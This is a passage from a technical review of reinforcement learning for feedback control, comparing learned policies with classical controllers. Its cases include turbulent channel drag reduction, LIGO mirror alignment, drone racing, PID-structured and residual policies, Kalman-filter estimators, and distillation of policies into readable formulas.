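Anticipation may also contribute. The policies have no memory, but training rewarded them for low drag over a long period. Guastoni and colleagues' policy raised drag sharply for a short time before lowering it, as one might expect from a controller that accepts higher drag early for lower drag later. This is weak evidence, because the agent may have had no way to avoid the early rise. Retraining with no weight on future rewards would test directly whether anticipation matters. The best possible result is to remove the turbulence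 altogether. In the small channel, the turbulence died out under two of Sonoda and colleagues' policies, but not from every starting flow, and turbulence in so small a channel is intermittent even without control. None of the policies from either group removed it in the larger channel. Bewley and colleagues had removed turbulence from a simulated channel in 2001 with classical optimal control, by planning ahead with a full simulation of the flow, which took far more computation.

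### Why a learned policy might switch

A proportional law is the best choice only if effort is expensive. Suppose that an action a, limited to values between −1 and 1, increases later reward by b·a and costs R·a². The best action is then

a = b/(2R), cut off at −1 and 1

With b = 0.4 and R = 1, the best action is 0.2, and it varies in proportion to b. With R = 0.01, the formula gives 20, which exceeds the limit of 1, so the best action is 1. If there is no penalty on effort, the best action is always at one limit or the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. LQR gives a proportional law because its cost function includes a quadratic penalty on effort.

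The agents that beat opposition control were not penalized for blowing and suction. When Sonoda and colleagues added a penalty on the square of the wall velocity, the policy changed roughly as this argument implies. With a small penalty, it stopped acting on weak fluctuations. With larger penalties, its map came to resemble that of opposition control, and they conclude that opposition control can be considered optimal when actuation is heavily penalized. That seems too strong, since the agents with the two largest penalties reduced drag by only 7% and 14% in the larger channel, well below opposition control's 23%. Still, the trend suggests that the learned law looks so unlike a classical one largely because actuation was not penalized. The drag figures also leave out the energy used for actuation, so the net energy savings are smaller, as Guastoni and colleagues acknowledge for their own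 results.

### Quieter mirrors at LIGO

LIGO detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors about four kilometres apart. The pressure of its laser light tends to tilt the mirrors, so feedback has to hold them in place. The sensors that measure the mirrors' angles work well at frequencies below a few hertz, but between 10 and 30 Hz they record almost nothing but noise. A controller that passes this noise on to the mirrors shakes them and hides the gravitational waves.

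The controller therefore has to act strongly below 3 Hz and hardly at all above 10 Hz. Its gain must fall by more than 200 decibels per tenfold increase in frequency, or a factor of about 18,000 between 3 and 8 Hz. Filters this steep delay the signal, which can make the loop unstable.

In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network for the most difficult of these alignment loops. They fitted a linear model to measurements of the observatory and trained the network on simulations from that model, varying the frequency of the unstable resonance and the strength of the ground vibration. The network then ran on the observatory without further learning.

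The main innovation was the reward. At every step, separate filters measure the slow part of the alignment error, the control signal in two overlapping bands between 8 and 30 Hz, and the control signal at higher frequencies. A formula converts each measurement into a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the scores. Multiplying the scores prevents the agent from compensating for a noisy band by doing well elsewhere. If three scores are 0.9 and the fourth is 0.05, the product is 0.04, whereas the average would be 0.69.

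The baseline was the observatory's usual linear controller, which its engineers designed by hand. In a run of more than ten minutes in December 2024, the policy reduced the control signal between 10 and 30 Hz from 0.79 to 0.025 units, a factor of more than 30, and by a factor of up to 100 in parts of the band. These reductions apply to one source of noise, not to the detector's total noise.

Over the same run, the alignment error rose from 11.3 to 33 units. By the paper's calibration, that is an increase from about 28 to 83 nanoradians, still well within the limit of 250. So the policy differed partly in giving up alignment accuracy that the observatory did not need. Engineers could make the same trade, but Buchli and colleagues explain that LIGO deliberately keeps its control loops in a safe but suboptimal configuration, because an outage would reduce observing time.

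To see how much of the improvement needs a neural network, the researchers compared the policy in simulation with a stronger baseline, the best linear controllers that convex optimisation could find under a given set of constraints. These had similar predicted performance, although the policy did better than those with a comparable length of memory. The linear controllers had help from a separate stabilising controller, but they also had to satisfy a conservative robustness condition, so better linear designs may exist. Most of the thirtyfold reduction therefore probably does not depend on nonlinearity.

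Nonlinearity seems to have helped with safety instead. When the researchers simulated a sudden disturbance close to the mirrors' unstable frequency, the optimised linear controller reacted violently, while the policy reacted mildly. They attribute the policy's mild reaction to its network's output function, which flattens as the action approaches its limit. They judged the linear controllers unfit for use on the real observatory.

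Less is known about the policy's internal computation. Buchli and colleagues measured how well a linear filter of the policy's input could account for its output at each frequency. Above about 2.5 Hz, a linear filter no longer describes the output well, so the policy responds nonlinearly there. This nonlinearity may be a by-product rather than the source of the low noise, because slightly distorting a large, slow signal also creates small components at higher frequencies. Fitting a linear filter to the policy and testing the filter in simulation would help settle this.

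Memory and the details of the reward probably mattered too. An earlier policy, which ran for nearly an hour in August 2024, reduced noise in the band by a factor of only about 4, with almost the same alignment error as the later policy. It received half a second of past readings instead of the later policy's full second. Its reward also penalised the whole alignment error, including the fast part that consists mostly of sensor noise. The network's architecture changed at the same time, so the effect of each change is unknown.

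### Drone racing and the choice of objective

The best attempt to separate the reasons a learned controller wins comes from drone racing, where a drone must fly through a series of gates as quickly as possible. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with two controllers based on model predictive control (MPC). At every step, an MPC controller uses a model to plan a short distance ahead and applies only the first action of the plan.

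The first MPC controller followed the fastest possible trajectory, which a separate program had computed in advance. The second, called contouring control, balanced progress along a path against distance from it, so it could adjust its timing. The learned policy had no path to follow and was rewarded for progress towards the next gate. The researchers tested all three from 50 starting positions on the simple drone model used to design them and on a more realistic one, and then on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs.

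| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | no successful runs | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no successful runs | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The learned policy was the slowest of the three on the simple model, but it kept working when the model was wrong. To find out why, Song and colleagues trained another policy to follow the precomputed trajectory, using the same cost function as the MPC controller. This policy tracked the trajectory less accurately than MPC on both the simple and the realistic model, so reinforcement learning was the worse optimiser when the objective was the same. Both controllers performed poorly on the realistic model.

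The same learning algorithm then trained one policy on each of the two objectives, without varying the drone's parameters during training. The policy trained on gate progress passed every gate on the realistic model, but the policy trained to follow the trajectory did not. The gate-progress policy flew closer to the middle of the gates, which left room for error. The fastest trajectory uses full thrust throughout, so a drone that drifts away from it has no spare thrust to return.

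This is good evidence for the researchers' view that the objective explains the win. The results for contouring control also fit, since both its objective and its success rate lie between those of the other two. But the objective and the optimiser are not completely separate, because gate progress is hard for standard MPC solvers to handle. The study did not include an MPC controller that optimised it. Being able to use such an objective is an advantage of reinforcement learning.

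The zeros in the table also make the classical approach look worse than it is. In earlier work, trajectory tracking completed every run on the real drone, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds, when the planned trajectory required less thrust than the drone could produce. Contouring control reached 5.8 seconds after being tuned by hand. The learned policy's lap times were 8% to 13% shorter than those of these more careful versions, but it failed in 15% of its real flights.

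### How strong was the baseline?

Song and colleagues gave both methods the same objective to compare the optimisers. *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2026) did something similar on more ordinary tasks, comparing four learning algorithms with LQI, which is LQR with the running sum of the error added to the state. The agents received the same state as LQI, and their reward was the negative of LQI's cost.

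On a linear model of a chemical reactor, the best agents were faster than LQI. One trained with TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG, settled in 3.3 seconds, compared with 7.7 for LQI. But LQI is already optimal under this cost for returning a linear plant to rest, so the faster agents must have made a different trade-off rather than found a better solution to that problem. One reason may be that the reward penalises the running sum of the error. LQI needs a nonzero sum to hold a new target, whereas an agent can get a higher reward by overshooting until the sum returns to zero. The two agents with the fastest initial response overshot by 13% and 35%.

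LQI's slow response also reflects its weights, which the researchers kept the same for every plant to avoid favouring the classical method. On the second plant, two masses joined by a spring, LQI instead followed the target more closely than any agent, but used two to three times as much control effort. The plant's gain would have to rise about elevenfold to destabilise LQI, but only 18% to 39% to destabilise the agents. However, LQI tolerated only 0.17 seconds of delay, compared with 0.25 to 0.52 seconds for the agents.

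The agents' most striking win came on a nonlinear model of an underwater vehicle. When the researchers combined rudder limits with dynamics missing from the design model, LQI oscillated without bound, while all four agents remained stable. LQI failed because its running sum wound up, and this controller lacked the usual correction for windup, so Agyei and colleagues do not claim that the agents are better than dedicated robust controllers. In tests on a real quadrotor, LQI had a smaller squared tracking error than any of the agents. The researchers conclude that the agents did not significantly outperform simple state feedback with integral action on standard tasks.

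A wider set of baselines leads to a similar conclusion. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) compares five learning algorithms with six classical or model-based controllers on a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipeline. Every controller used the same vehicle model and was tested over 30 randomised episodes. Two learned policies succeeded in every episode and tracked accurately. So did feedback linearisation, a classical method that uses the model to cancel the nonlinear terms in the vehicle's dynamics. PID also succeeded every time but tracked somewhat less accurately.

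### Fifty training runs on an industrial task

The Industrial Benchmark is a simulated plant with three controls. One moves the output, and the other two, called gain and shift, affect energy use and wear. The controller has to raise the output from 50 to 70 while keeping energy use and wear low. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) trained 50 agents from scratch with each of three algorithms and compared them with a PI controller that operated only the first control.

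The best TD3 agent scored −204.92, and the PI controller scored −291.56, where higher is better. The agent held gain at its minimum and shift at its maximum. When the researchers fixed both at these values and retuned the PI controller, it scored −203.46. So the agent's advantage came from two constants, and its feedback was no better than the PI controller's. Both constants are at the ends of their ranges, so trying the PI controller at the four combinations of extreme values would have found them, although Gu and colleagues describe them as non-obvious.

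Most users would also end up with a worse agent than the best one. The TD3 and DDPG agents scored either close to the best or very poorly. In one failed run, a TD3 agent drove the output to 100 instead of 70. The paper's reward subtracts 9 points per step for an error of 30, while the best agent lost about 1 point per step in total. Agents trained with the third algorithm, SAC, scored inconsistently and tended to oscillate before settling.

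The DDPG agent examined in detail learned a bang-bang policy and never settled at the target. This was a fault of training, since a TD3 agent with the same reward settled smoothly and scored much better. Gu and colleagues point to a known weakness of DDPG, whose critic tends to overestimate the value of extreme actions. In the turbulent channel, by contrast, switching between extremes was an improvement, because drag fell as researchers manually made the control law switch more sharply.

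Training was unreliable in the channel-flow studies too. Guastoni and colleagues trained three agents from each of six starting flows. Some agents never learned to reduce drag, and the researchers left those runs out of the average learning curve. Sonoda and colleagues found that a network with two hidden layers of eight units failed to reduce drag, but a single layer of eight worked well.

Training that often fails can still produce a reliable controller. If a simulator is available, engineers can train many agents, discard the failures and deploy one that works. The successful channel-flow policies performed consistently from all six starting flows. However, the best score from many runs tends to overstate how good the chosen policy is. If 50 equally good policies have scores that vary by chance, the highest score will on average be 2.25 standard deviations above their true mean. Gu and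 colleagues scored each agent on a single episode, and Agyei and colleagues reported the best of five runs for each algorithm. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes would remove this bias.

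## Is it better to build classical structure in than to wait for it to be learned?

Many designers choose the form of the controller themselves because training from scratch is unreliable. They make the policy a PID controller, give a neural network PID-like summaries of past errors, or use a network to correct an already tuned controller. They can also put a Kalman filter between the sensors and the policy.

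In the experiments below, built-in structure helped most when training data were scarce or when the plant changed after training. General-purpose networks often caught up when they had more data or more varied data, and on some tasks they did better.

### A policy with four weights

Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed treating a PID controller as a very small neural network inside an actor-critic method. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, tried this on a real water tank. Water drains from the tank while a pump refills it, and the controller must move the level between targets such as 60 and 65 centimetres. The policy is the incremental PID law with a correction for windup, so it has only four trainable weights.

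The critic, a much larger recurrent network, predicts how a small change in the action would affect future reward. Training adjusts each gain in proportion to that predicted effect times the signal the gain multiplies. For example, if the critic predicts that more flow would increase future reward whenever the level is below its target, the integral gain rises. After training, engineers can discard the critic and load the gains into a standard industrial controller.

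Lawrence and colleagues trained on the tank itself, without a simulator. If tracking became too poor, a supervising program switched to known safe gains. With the initial gains, the system either overshot the target by about 40% or took three and a half minutes to settle. Each run reached its best performance within 40 minutes, or about ten changes of target. The researchers attribute this speed to the small number of weights and to a PID controller's ability to follow a target before any training.

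With the learned gains, the absolute error summed over a change of target averaged 39.3 across three runs. A standard tuning formula, SIMC, gave 47.7, and the commercial autotuner Accutune III gave 54.1, although it needs only about ten minutes. The comparison is biased towards the learned gains because the reward consisted mostly of the absolute error, which neither of the other methods minimises. A direct search over the gains might have done as well.

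Fixing the form of the controller did not fully determine its gains. Two runs with the same reward but different initial gains ended with different final gains, giving maximum sensitivities (a measure of how close a loop is to instability) of 1.35 and 1.25. A reward that is nearly flat around the optimum would explain this.

*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) describes a looser design, in which a neural network chooses new PID gains at every step and a PID layer computes the action from them. The layer uses the incremental form to avoid jumps in the action when the gains change. If the running integral is 100 and the network raises Ki from 0.10 to 0.12, the ordinary PID law changes the action by 2 even when the error is zero. The incremental law adds only Ki times the present error, which is zero in this case. Because the gains can vary with the state,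 this controller can be strongly nonlinear, and its gains at one moment do not describe its behaviour at another.

### Giving a network PID-like summaries of the past

A recurrent network has to learn what to remember, but Char and Schneider (2023) argue in *PID-Inspired Inductive Biases for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Control Tasks* that for many control tasks it is enough to add up past observations and take differences between them. Their simpler encoder, PIDE, computes the error, its running sum and its rate of change for every signal with a target, and feeds these to a small neural policy. The policy can combine them nonlinearly and coordinate several actuators, which separate PID loops cannot do.

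PIDE works only where there is a target to follow. The general version, GPIDE, learns which quantities to accumulate. At every step it takes the previous observation, action and reward together with the latest change in the observation, and forms learned linear combinations of them. Six "heads" then combine these over time:

- One head adds them up, like the integral term.
- Three heads apply exponential smoothing, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on the newest value. This is the same form as the steady Kalman filter for a random walk, though with preset weights.
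- Two heads use attention, which learns its own weights.

A final network merges the six results into the summary that the policy receives.

Char and Schneider compared these encoders with a GRU, a transformer and tuned PID controllers. One task was to push a mass on a spring to a target position, and a harder version used two connected masses. They also controlled a simulated tokamak, training on a simple simulator and testing on a more realistic one built from data. Scores in the table run from 0 for the worst result in each test environment to 100 for the best.

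| Test | PID | GRU | Transformer | PIDE | GPIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mass, average of five tests | 25 | 74 | 77 | 67 | 71 |
| Two masses, average of five tests | 51 | 18 | 57 | 91 | 83 |
| One mass, trained on one plant, tested on varied plants | 37 | 0 | 54 | 35 | 30 |
| Two masses, trained on one plant, tested on varied plants | 64 | 0 | 60 | 79 | 64 |
| Plasma pressure, new simulator | 89 | 41 | 40 | 0 | 55 |
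| Plasma pressure and rotation, new simulator | 84 | 40 | 33 | 0 | 51 |

On the harder spring task, both PID-inspired encoders clearly beat the GRU and the transformer. PIDE also handled changed dynamics well on this task. It scored 87 on varied plants after training on such plants and 79 after training on only one, while the GRU's score fell from 52 to 0.

The single mass is a counterexample, because the GRU scored 100 there and PIDE 70 when every method trained on widely varied plants. The GRU fell to 0 only after training on a single plant. This suggests that it had learned a summary of the past that worked well for the plants it had seen but not for others.

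Neither encoder was as robust as plain PID on the tokamak. PIDE did worst after training on the simple simulator. It performed poorly even in that simulator, which Char and Schneider call curious. When they trained it on the realistic simulator, it scored 98 and 100, so the PID features contained enough information for good control.

GPIDE was also tested on simulated walking robots with either the positions or the velocities hidden. On a scale where 0 is a policy without memory and 100 is one that sees everything, GPIDE averaged 63. The best earlier method, which used a GRU, averaged 37. The two used different learning algorithms, so the encoder may not explain the whole difference. A transformer trained with the same algorithm as GPIDE averaged 8.

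Replacing the attention heads with more smoothing heads raised the average score by 11% on the walking robots and 5% on the two masses, but lowered it by 8% on the single mass. Using attention alone lowered the score by 39% on the walking robots and 55% on the two masses. In the walking tasks, the learned attention weights looked like a poor copy of exponential smoothing. This is a small piece of evidence for rediscovery, because attention could have weighted the past in many other ways, and training on reward moved it towards a classical filter.

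### Correcting a tuned controller

Residual learning trains a network to add to the action of an existing controller. *Residual MPC* (2025) writes the policy as the sum of a nominal controller and a learned residual, and reports that earlier work with this approach improved training speed and final performance. *Structured Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) similarly adds the outputs of a linear module and a nonlinear one. The linear module was meant to stabilise the plant locally, and the nonlinear one to provide more forward-looking control.

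Félix-Arredondo and colleagues ran a careful test of residual learning over long horizons, in which they added the bounded output of a recurrent network with eight hidden units to the output of a PID controller. The network's output weights start at zero, so the combined controller initially behaves exactly like the PID controller. Unlike the do-nothing LQG controller discussed earlier, it has a nonzero gradient at this starting point because its hidden units are already active.

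The researchers used three families of simulated plants: a linear oscillator, an oscillator with a nonlinear spring, and a plant whose input passes through a saturating curve (the Hammerstein family). Halfway through each episode, a constant offset began to act on the actuator. The benchmark was a single PID controller for each family, tuned with 650 to 1,300 times as many simulated episodes as one training run of the residual. Before generating test data, they set their main criterion that adding a residual to a PID controller with generic gains should cut the cost by at least 5%. The table gives average changes in cost on 64 unseen plants per family, over 20 training runs.

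| Controller, compared with the tuned PID | Linear | Nonlinear spring | Hammerstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, starting from the tuned PID | −3.5% | −3.5% | −1.9% |
| Residual, starting from generic gains | −3.7% | +14.0% | +3.0% |
| PID alone, with further training from the tuned gains | −1.1% | −0.8% | −1.7% |

Starting from the tuned gains gave a small but consistent improvement. When it started from generic gains, the controller missed the 5% criterion in every family and did worse than the benchmark in two. But the benchmark had a much larger tuning budget. The researchers also tuned a PID controller with about as many episodes as the residual. Their figures imply that the generic start was about 17% better than this PID controller on the linear plants, 6% worse on the nonlinear springs and roughly equal on the Hammerstein plants.

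The last row of the table comes from an experiment added after the test results were seen. Training the PID gains further, without a residual, reproduced 30% and 22% of the improvement on the two kinds of oscillator, but 87% on the Hammerstein plants. So the recurrent part probably accounts for most of the improvement on the oscillators.

The residual was large. On the two oscillators, its average size was 1.3 and 1.0 times that of the action applied to the plant, so it must often have opposed the PID command or pushed the total beyond the actuator's limits. The PID gains alone therefore give a misleading picture of what this controller does. The benefit also depends on the error measure. The cost used squared error, while the average absolute error stayed about the same on the oscillators and rose from 0.057 to 0.074 on the Hammerstein plants. The residual may have reduced large errors while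 slightly increasing small ones, but the researchers did not test this.

### The most that a correction could gain

For their simpler one-step objective, Félix-Arredondo and colleagues could calculate exactly how much any controller can improve on PID. On the quadratic plant from earlier sections, the best action is a PID action minus 0.109e². The cost of any controller exceeds the minimum by 2.2 times the average squared difference between its action and this best one. The best PID controller gets everything right except the quadratic term. The errors in the example follow a standard normal distribution, for which the average of e⁴ is 3, so the excess cost is

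2.2 × 3 × 0.109² = 0.0785

The best PID controller has a total cost of 1.335, and taking the lowest-cost action in every state would reduce that by 5.88%. No network of any size can improve on the PID controller by more than this. Adding a constant offset to the PID controller would close a third of the gap, leaving a difference of 4.00% of the offset controller's cost.

The researchers chose the plant's quadratic coefficient, and the gap grows with its square, so 5.88% is not a typical figure for nonlinear plants. That figure also doesn't limit the results over long horizons, where the objective and the plants are different. The calculation still helps in judging a learned correction, because extra capacity is useful only if it can represent some part of the best action that PID cannot.

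### Estimators in front of the policy

Designers can also build in the state estimate. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Visual Servo Control with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Nobar, Rupenyan and colleagues, 2026) uses a Kalman filter to help a robot arm follow an object on a conveyor belt. The camera's measurements arrive 70 to 150 milliseconds late, and in that time the object moves 2.4 to 5.2 millimetres at the belt's nominal speed. The filter stores its past estimates, corrects the one from the moment the camera took the picture, and projects the result forward to the present using the belt's measured speed. The learned part of the controller therefore does not have to learn to compensate for this delay.

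Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025), in *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning*, did something similar for a chaotic system, the flame-front equation from the section on spatial filters. They used an ensemble Kalman filter, which predicts the flow with many copies of a model (50 in their main tests) and takes the spread between the copies as the variance of the prediction. When readings arrived, the filter calculated a Kalman gain from this spread and moved every copy towards the readings. The agent, trained with DDPG, received the average of the copies as if it were the true state.

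The agent needed at least eight sensors to stabilise the system without the filter, but three were enough with it. The filtered agent's readings also had 10% noise and arrived only at every tenth step, while the unfiltered agent had noiseless readings at every step. The models inside the filter were imperfect. One kept only 16 of the 64 wave components in the simulated system, and the other was a recurrent network trained on simulations with random actions.

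Ozan and colleagues argue that learning an estimator and a controller together is a hard optimisation problem, and that separating them makes training more stable. Their comparison does not test this directly, because the DDPG agent without the filter seems to have had no memory. The agent with the filter also had an advantage, because the filter's models were built with knowledge of the whole system, either from the equation or from complete simulation data. A recurrent agent with the same three sensors would be a better test of whether agents can learn such an estimator unaided.

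In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates*, Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026) train a small humanoid robot to dribble a ball into a goal using only its own sensors. The robot locates itself with an unscented Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear motion by passing a few chosen points through the motion model, and it tracks the ball with another Kalman filter. Because the ball often leaves the camera's view, the researchers added a learned model that follows the classical cycle of prediction and correction. A recurrent network predicts the situation from the robot's own movements while the ball is hidden, then corrects its prediction when the ball reappears. The network learns partly by predicting later ball positions and partly from the critic's errors.

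Each method had 50 demonstrations and 7,000 actions on the real robot. In a later test from five ball positions, the robot with the learned model scored from all five within four minutes each, while a GRU policy scored from four and a policy without memory from none. The learned model beat the GRU by only one goal, so the five simulated training runs per method are better evidence. Over the first 60,000 steps, average success was 60% with the learned model and 47% with the GRU, but by 100,000 steps the two were about equal. The policy without memory still almost never scored.

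That last result does not show that classical estimates are inadequate, because the system replaced its estimated position with a placeholder value when the ball was out of sight. A Kalman filter could have kept predicting the position, and a policy without memory might have done much better with those predictions.

### What the need for help implies

Designers may build in classical structure for practical reasons, even if they haven't seen agents fail to learn it. Lawrence and colleagues wanted controller gains that ordinary factory hardware could use, and Gao and colleagues had only about an hour of robot time per method. Such design choices are therefore weaker evidence against unaided rediscovery than experiments that compare both approaches.

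Those experiments suggest that the amount and variety of training data often limit unaided learning. The GRU on the soccer robot eventually matched the model with built-in prediction and correction, and the GRU on the single mass did best of all after training on varied plants. A general network can therefore learn a memory that works as well as built-in structure, but it's unclear whether it learned the same computation, because neither group compared the GRU's memory with a classical estimate.

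The residual experiment is less encouraging. The network with the generic start already contained an exact PID controller, including the integral term, and only had to learn good gains and a useful correction. In two of the three families it did not match the tuned controller's performance, and its learning curves suggest that it needed more training. A network without the built-in controller would also have to learn the integral. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues planned to test ordinary recurrent networks and LSTMs too, but dropped them to save computation, so it remains unknown how much training that would take.

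When a system with built-in structure succeeds, only the learned parts can count as rediscovery. On the water tank, the learned parts were four numbers. On the chaotic system, the agent learned how to respond to the state but not how to estimate it.

### When built-in structure limits performance

Building in a fixed form rules out any better controller that does not fit it. In the turbulent channel, an agent restricted to a linear law on the wall-normal velocity could not have found the more effective switching law on the streamwise velocity. Char and Schneider acknowledge that their encoders give up flexibility for robustness, and they doubt that GPIDE suits tasks in which an agent must remember a particular event, such as picking up a key.

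For the robot arm on the conveyor, Nobar and colleagues started with a PI controller that also used the target's speed and a slightly wrong model of the arm's geometry. From its frequency response, they derived a lower bound on the tracking error for a class of such controllers, given the uncertainty in the geometry. They then trained a correction in simulation and used it on the real arm without further training. Across several belt speeds, the average error fell from 1.1–1.4 millimetres to 0.3–0.7 millimetres, below the bound.

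The correction received two inputs that the PI law does not use, the joint velocities and the correction's own previous output. During training, the researchers limited it to 10% of the maximum joint speed, so a large improvement did not require giving the network most of the control. However, they define tracking error relative to the Kalman filter's estimate of the object's position, so it does not include any error in that estimate. The bound also covers only PI controllers of this form, and not, for example, an adaptive classical controller that estimated the error in the arm's geometry, which might achieve a similar improvement without a neural network.

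## Can a trained policy be replaced by a formula that people can read?

Engineers can train a network freely and simplify it afterwards, instead of choosing a controller's form before training. The usual method is distillation, in which they run the trained policy, record its inputs and actions, fit a simpler controller to the recordings, and test that controller on the plant in place of the network. On small benchmark tasks, the simpler controller often scores about as well as the network, but it can fail in conditions that the network handles.

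Engineers who replace the network with a formula no longer have to trust the network, because they can check the formula instead. If the network stays in control, the formula only describes it, and may be wrong in the same situations where the network fails.

### Fitting a simpler controller

The simplest replacement is a linear policy. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) fits linear policies to agents trained with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a deep network. The linear policies performed similarly to the original agents on a pendulum task and a task where a car must escape a valley. The fit did not need to be exact in the car task because small errors in the action had little effect.

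The formula can also be a PID controller. *A Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Approach for PID Design* chooses the gains that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learned policy and the PID controller, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If both produce Gaussian actions with the same fixed variance, minimising the divergence amounts to least squares, so the gains can be as poorly determined as in any other regression on PID features.

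A single linear law cannot copy a policy whose gains vary across the state space. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) therefore divides the space into Voronoi cells, each containing the states closest to one chosen point, and fits a linear controller in each cell. The combined controller performed about as well as the original policy. This form suits networks like the one Xu and Tran used on their pendulum, which already apply a fixed set of gains in each region, although those regions are not generally Voronoi cells.

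Decision trees are easier to read but can choose only from a fixed list of actions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a pendulum-balancing TD3 agent into a shallow tree. The tree switched rapidly between extreme actions, and the pendulum settled into a permanent oscillation. This happens when the tree has no action small enough to correct a small error. For example, if the plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and the tree can choose only 0.1 or −0.1, a state of 0.03 moves to −0.07, then back to 0.03, and never reaches zero.

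### Why a close fit can fail in the loop

*Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) defines distillation accuracy as the percentage of inputs on which the formula and the network choose the same action. For continuous actions, the equivalent is the share of variance that the formula explains. Neither measures how the formula behaves when its actions determine its next inputs.

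A formula can closely match a policy's actions and still fail to stabilize the plant. For example, the policy u = −0.22x stabilizes the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), which is unstable without control. The loop multiplies x by 0.98 at every step, so only 13% of a deviation remains after 100 steps. If distillation gives u = −0.19x and the recorded states average zero, the formula explains 98% of the variance in the policy's actions. But its loop multiplies x by 1.01 at every step, so a deviation grows to 2.7 times its original size after 100 steps.

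Errors also accumulate when the loop remains stable, and they accumulate much more in slow loops. If the formula has the right gain but adds a constant error of 0.01 to each action, the state in a loop that shrinks deviations by 2% per step settles at 0.01 × (1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + …) = 0.5. In a loop that halves deviations at every step, the same error would shift the state by only 0.02.

Average agreement can also hide errors in rare states. Suppose a balancing robot receives one hard push every 1,000 steps and needs five unusual actions to recover. A formula that gets only those five actions wrong agrees with the network 99.5% of the time, but the robot falls after every push. One remedy is to run the formula, record the states it reaches, and refit it using the network's actions in those states.

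### A pendulum formula and its hidden failures

Symbolic regression searches over formulas as well as their coefficients. Some researchers use it to search directly for the formula that earns the most reward, without training a network. *BASIL* (2025) evolves rules this way. Its three rules for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing its free end above a line, earned an average reward of −75.1.

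Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, also search the space of formulas directly. For a pendulum that starts at a random angle and has to reach the top, they found

a = −7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27

where a is the torque, θ the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity. The simulator limits the torque to between −2 and 2.

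Near the top, sin θ is about θ and cos θ is about 1, so the formula becomes a = −20.5θ − 3.1ω + 0.27. This is a PD controller with a constant offset. With the benchmark's standard constants, the offset leaves the pendulum resting about one degree from upright. Near the bottom, cos θ is about −1, which reverses the sign of the ω term. The torque then pushes in the direction of motion and adds energy to the swing. The PD form, the offset and the sign change would all be hard to find in a network's weights.

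A readable formula can also be compared with LQR. For the benchmark's reward and time step, ignoring the torque limit, the LQR gains are 19.7 on the angle and 5.3 on the velocity. The formula's angle gain is within 4% of the LQR value, but its velocity gain is about 40% lower. The close match on the angle gain is weak evidence of rediscovery, because the torque reaches its limit at around six degrees and another formula, described below, scored nearly as well with gains of 8.2 and 2.1.

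*Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (Cyranka, Church and Lessard, 2023) tests the formula in a slightly different simulator. The training simulator updates the velocity and then uses the new velocity to update the angle, while the alternative, explicit Euler, uses the old velocity. The paper also distills formulas and a small network from a deep TD3 network. The table gives average returns over 100 episodes; closer to zero is better.

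| Controller | Training simulator | Explicit Euler |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Distilled network with 10 hidden units | −157 | −304 |
| Landajuela and colleagues' formula | −150 | −703 |
| Distilled formula, tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| Distilled formula, tuned by gradient descent | −207 | −604 |

In the training simulator, the first formula matches the deep network almost exactly. With the other update rule, explicit Euler, its average penalty is five times as large because some starting positions lead to a permanent oscillation away from the top. The PD law near the top doesn't cause the increase, since it still shrinks small deviations by about 20% per step with explicit Euler, compared with about 27% in the training simulator.

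Cyranka and colleagues proved that such orbits exist. They wrote an orbit as a list of states, each of which had to follow from the one before, and used a computer to show that an exact solution lies near their approximate one. They calculated upper and lower bounds on every number, so rounding errors could not invalidate the proof. For Landajuela and colleagues' formula, these orbits exist under both update rules at time steps as short as 0.001 seconds. The failures are therefore not caused by a coarse simulation, and the coarse simulator used in training had made the formula look safer than it was.

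Fitting a formula to the network's actions gave a mean return of only −1,061. Cyranka and colleagues then tuned its coefficients for reward, which produced the much better scores in the table. After this tuning, the formula no longer had to agree with the network, so it can replace the network without reliably showing how the network works.

In the training simulator, a search for the worst starting positions found one from which a distilled formula scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps. A pendulum that hangs straight down the whole time gets this score, because the penalty there is π² per step. Both distilled formulas lack a constant term, so they apply no torque when the pendulum hangs exactly still. The worst result found for the deep network in the same simulator was −426.4.

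Cyranka and colleagues conclude that controllers with fewer parameters are less robust. On their second task, swinging up a pole on a cart, the formula again lost much more performance than the deep network when the update rule changed. But two tasks and a few controllers are too few to show that this holds in general. Each controller also trained with only one update rule, and varying that rule during the search might have prevented many of the failures.

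### Sparse polynomials

Sparse dictionary methods restrict the search to sums of terms from a fixed list, such as all products of up to three inputs. The best known is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which fits the coefficients by regression, deletes the small ones and fits again. This is much faster than searching over arbitrary formulas.

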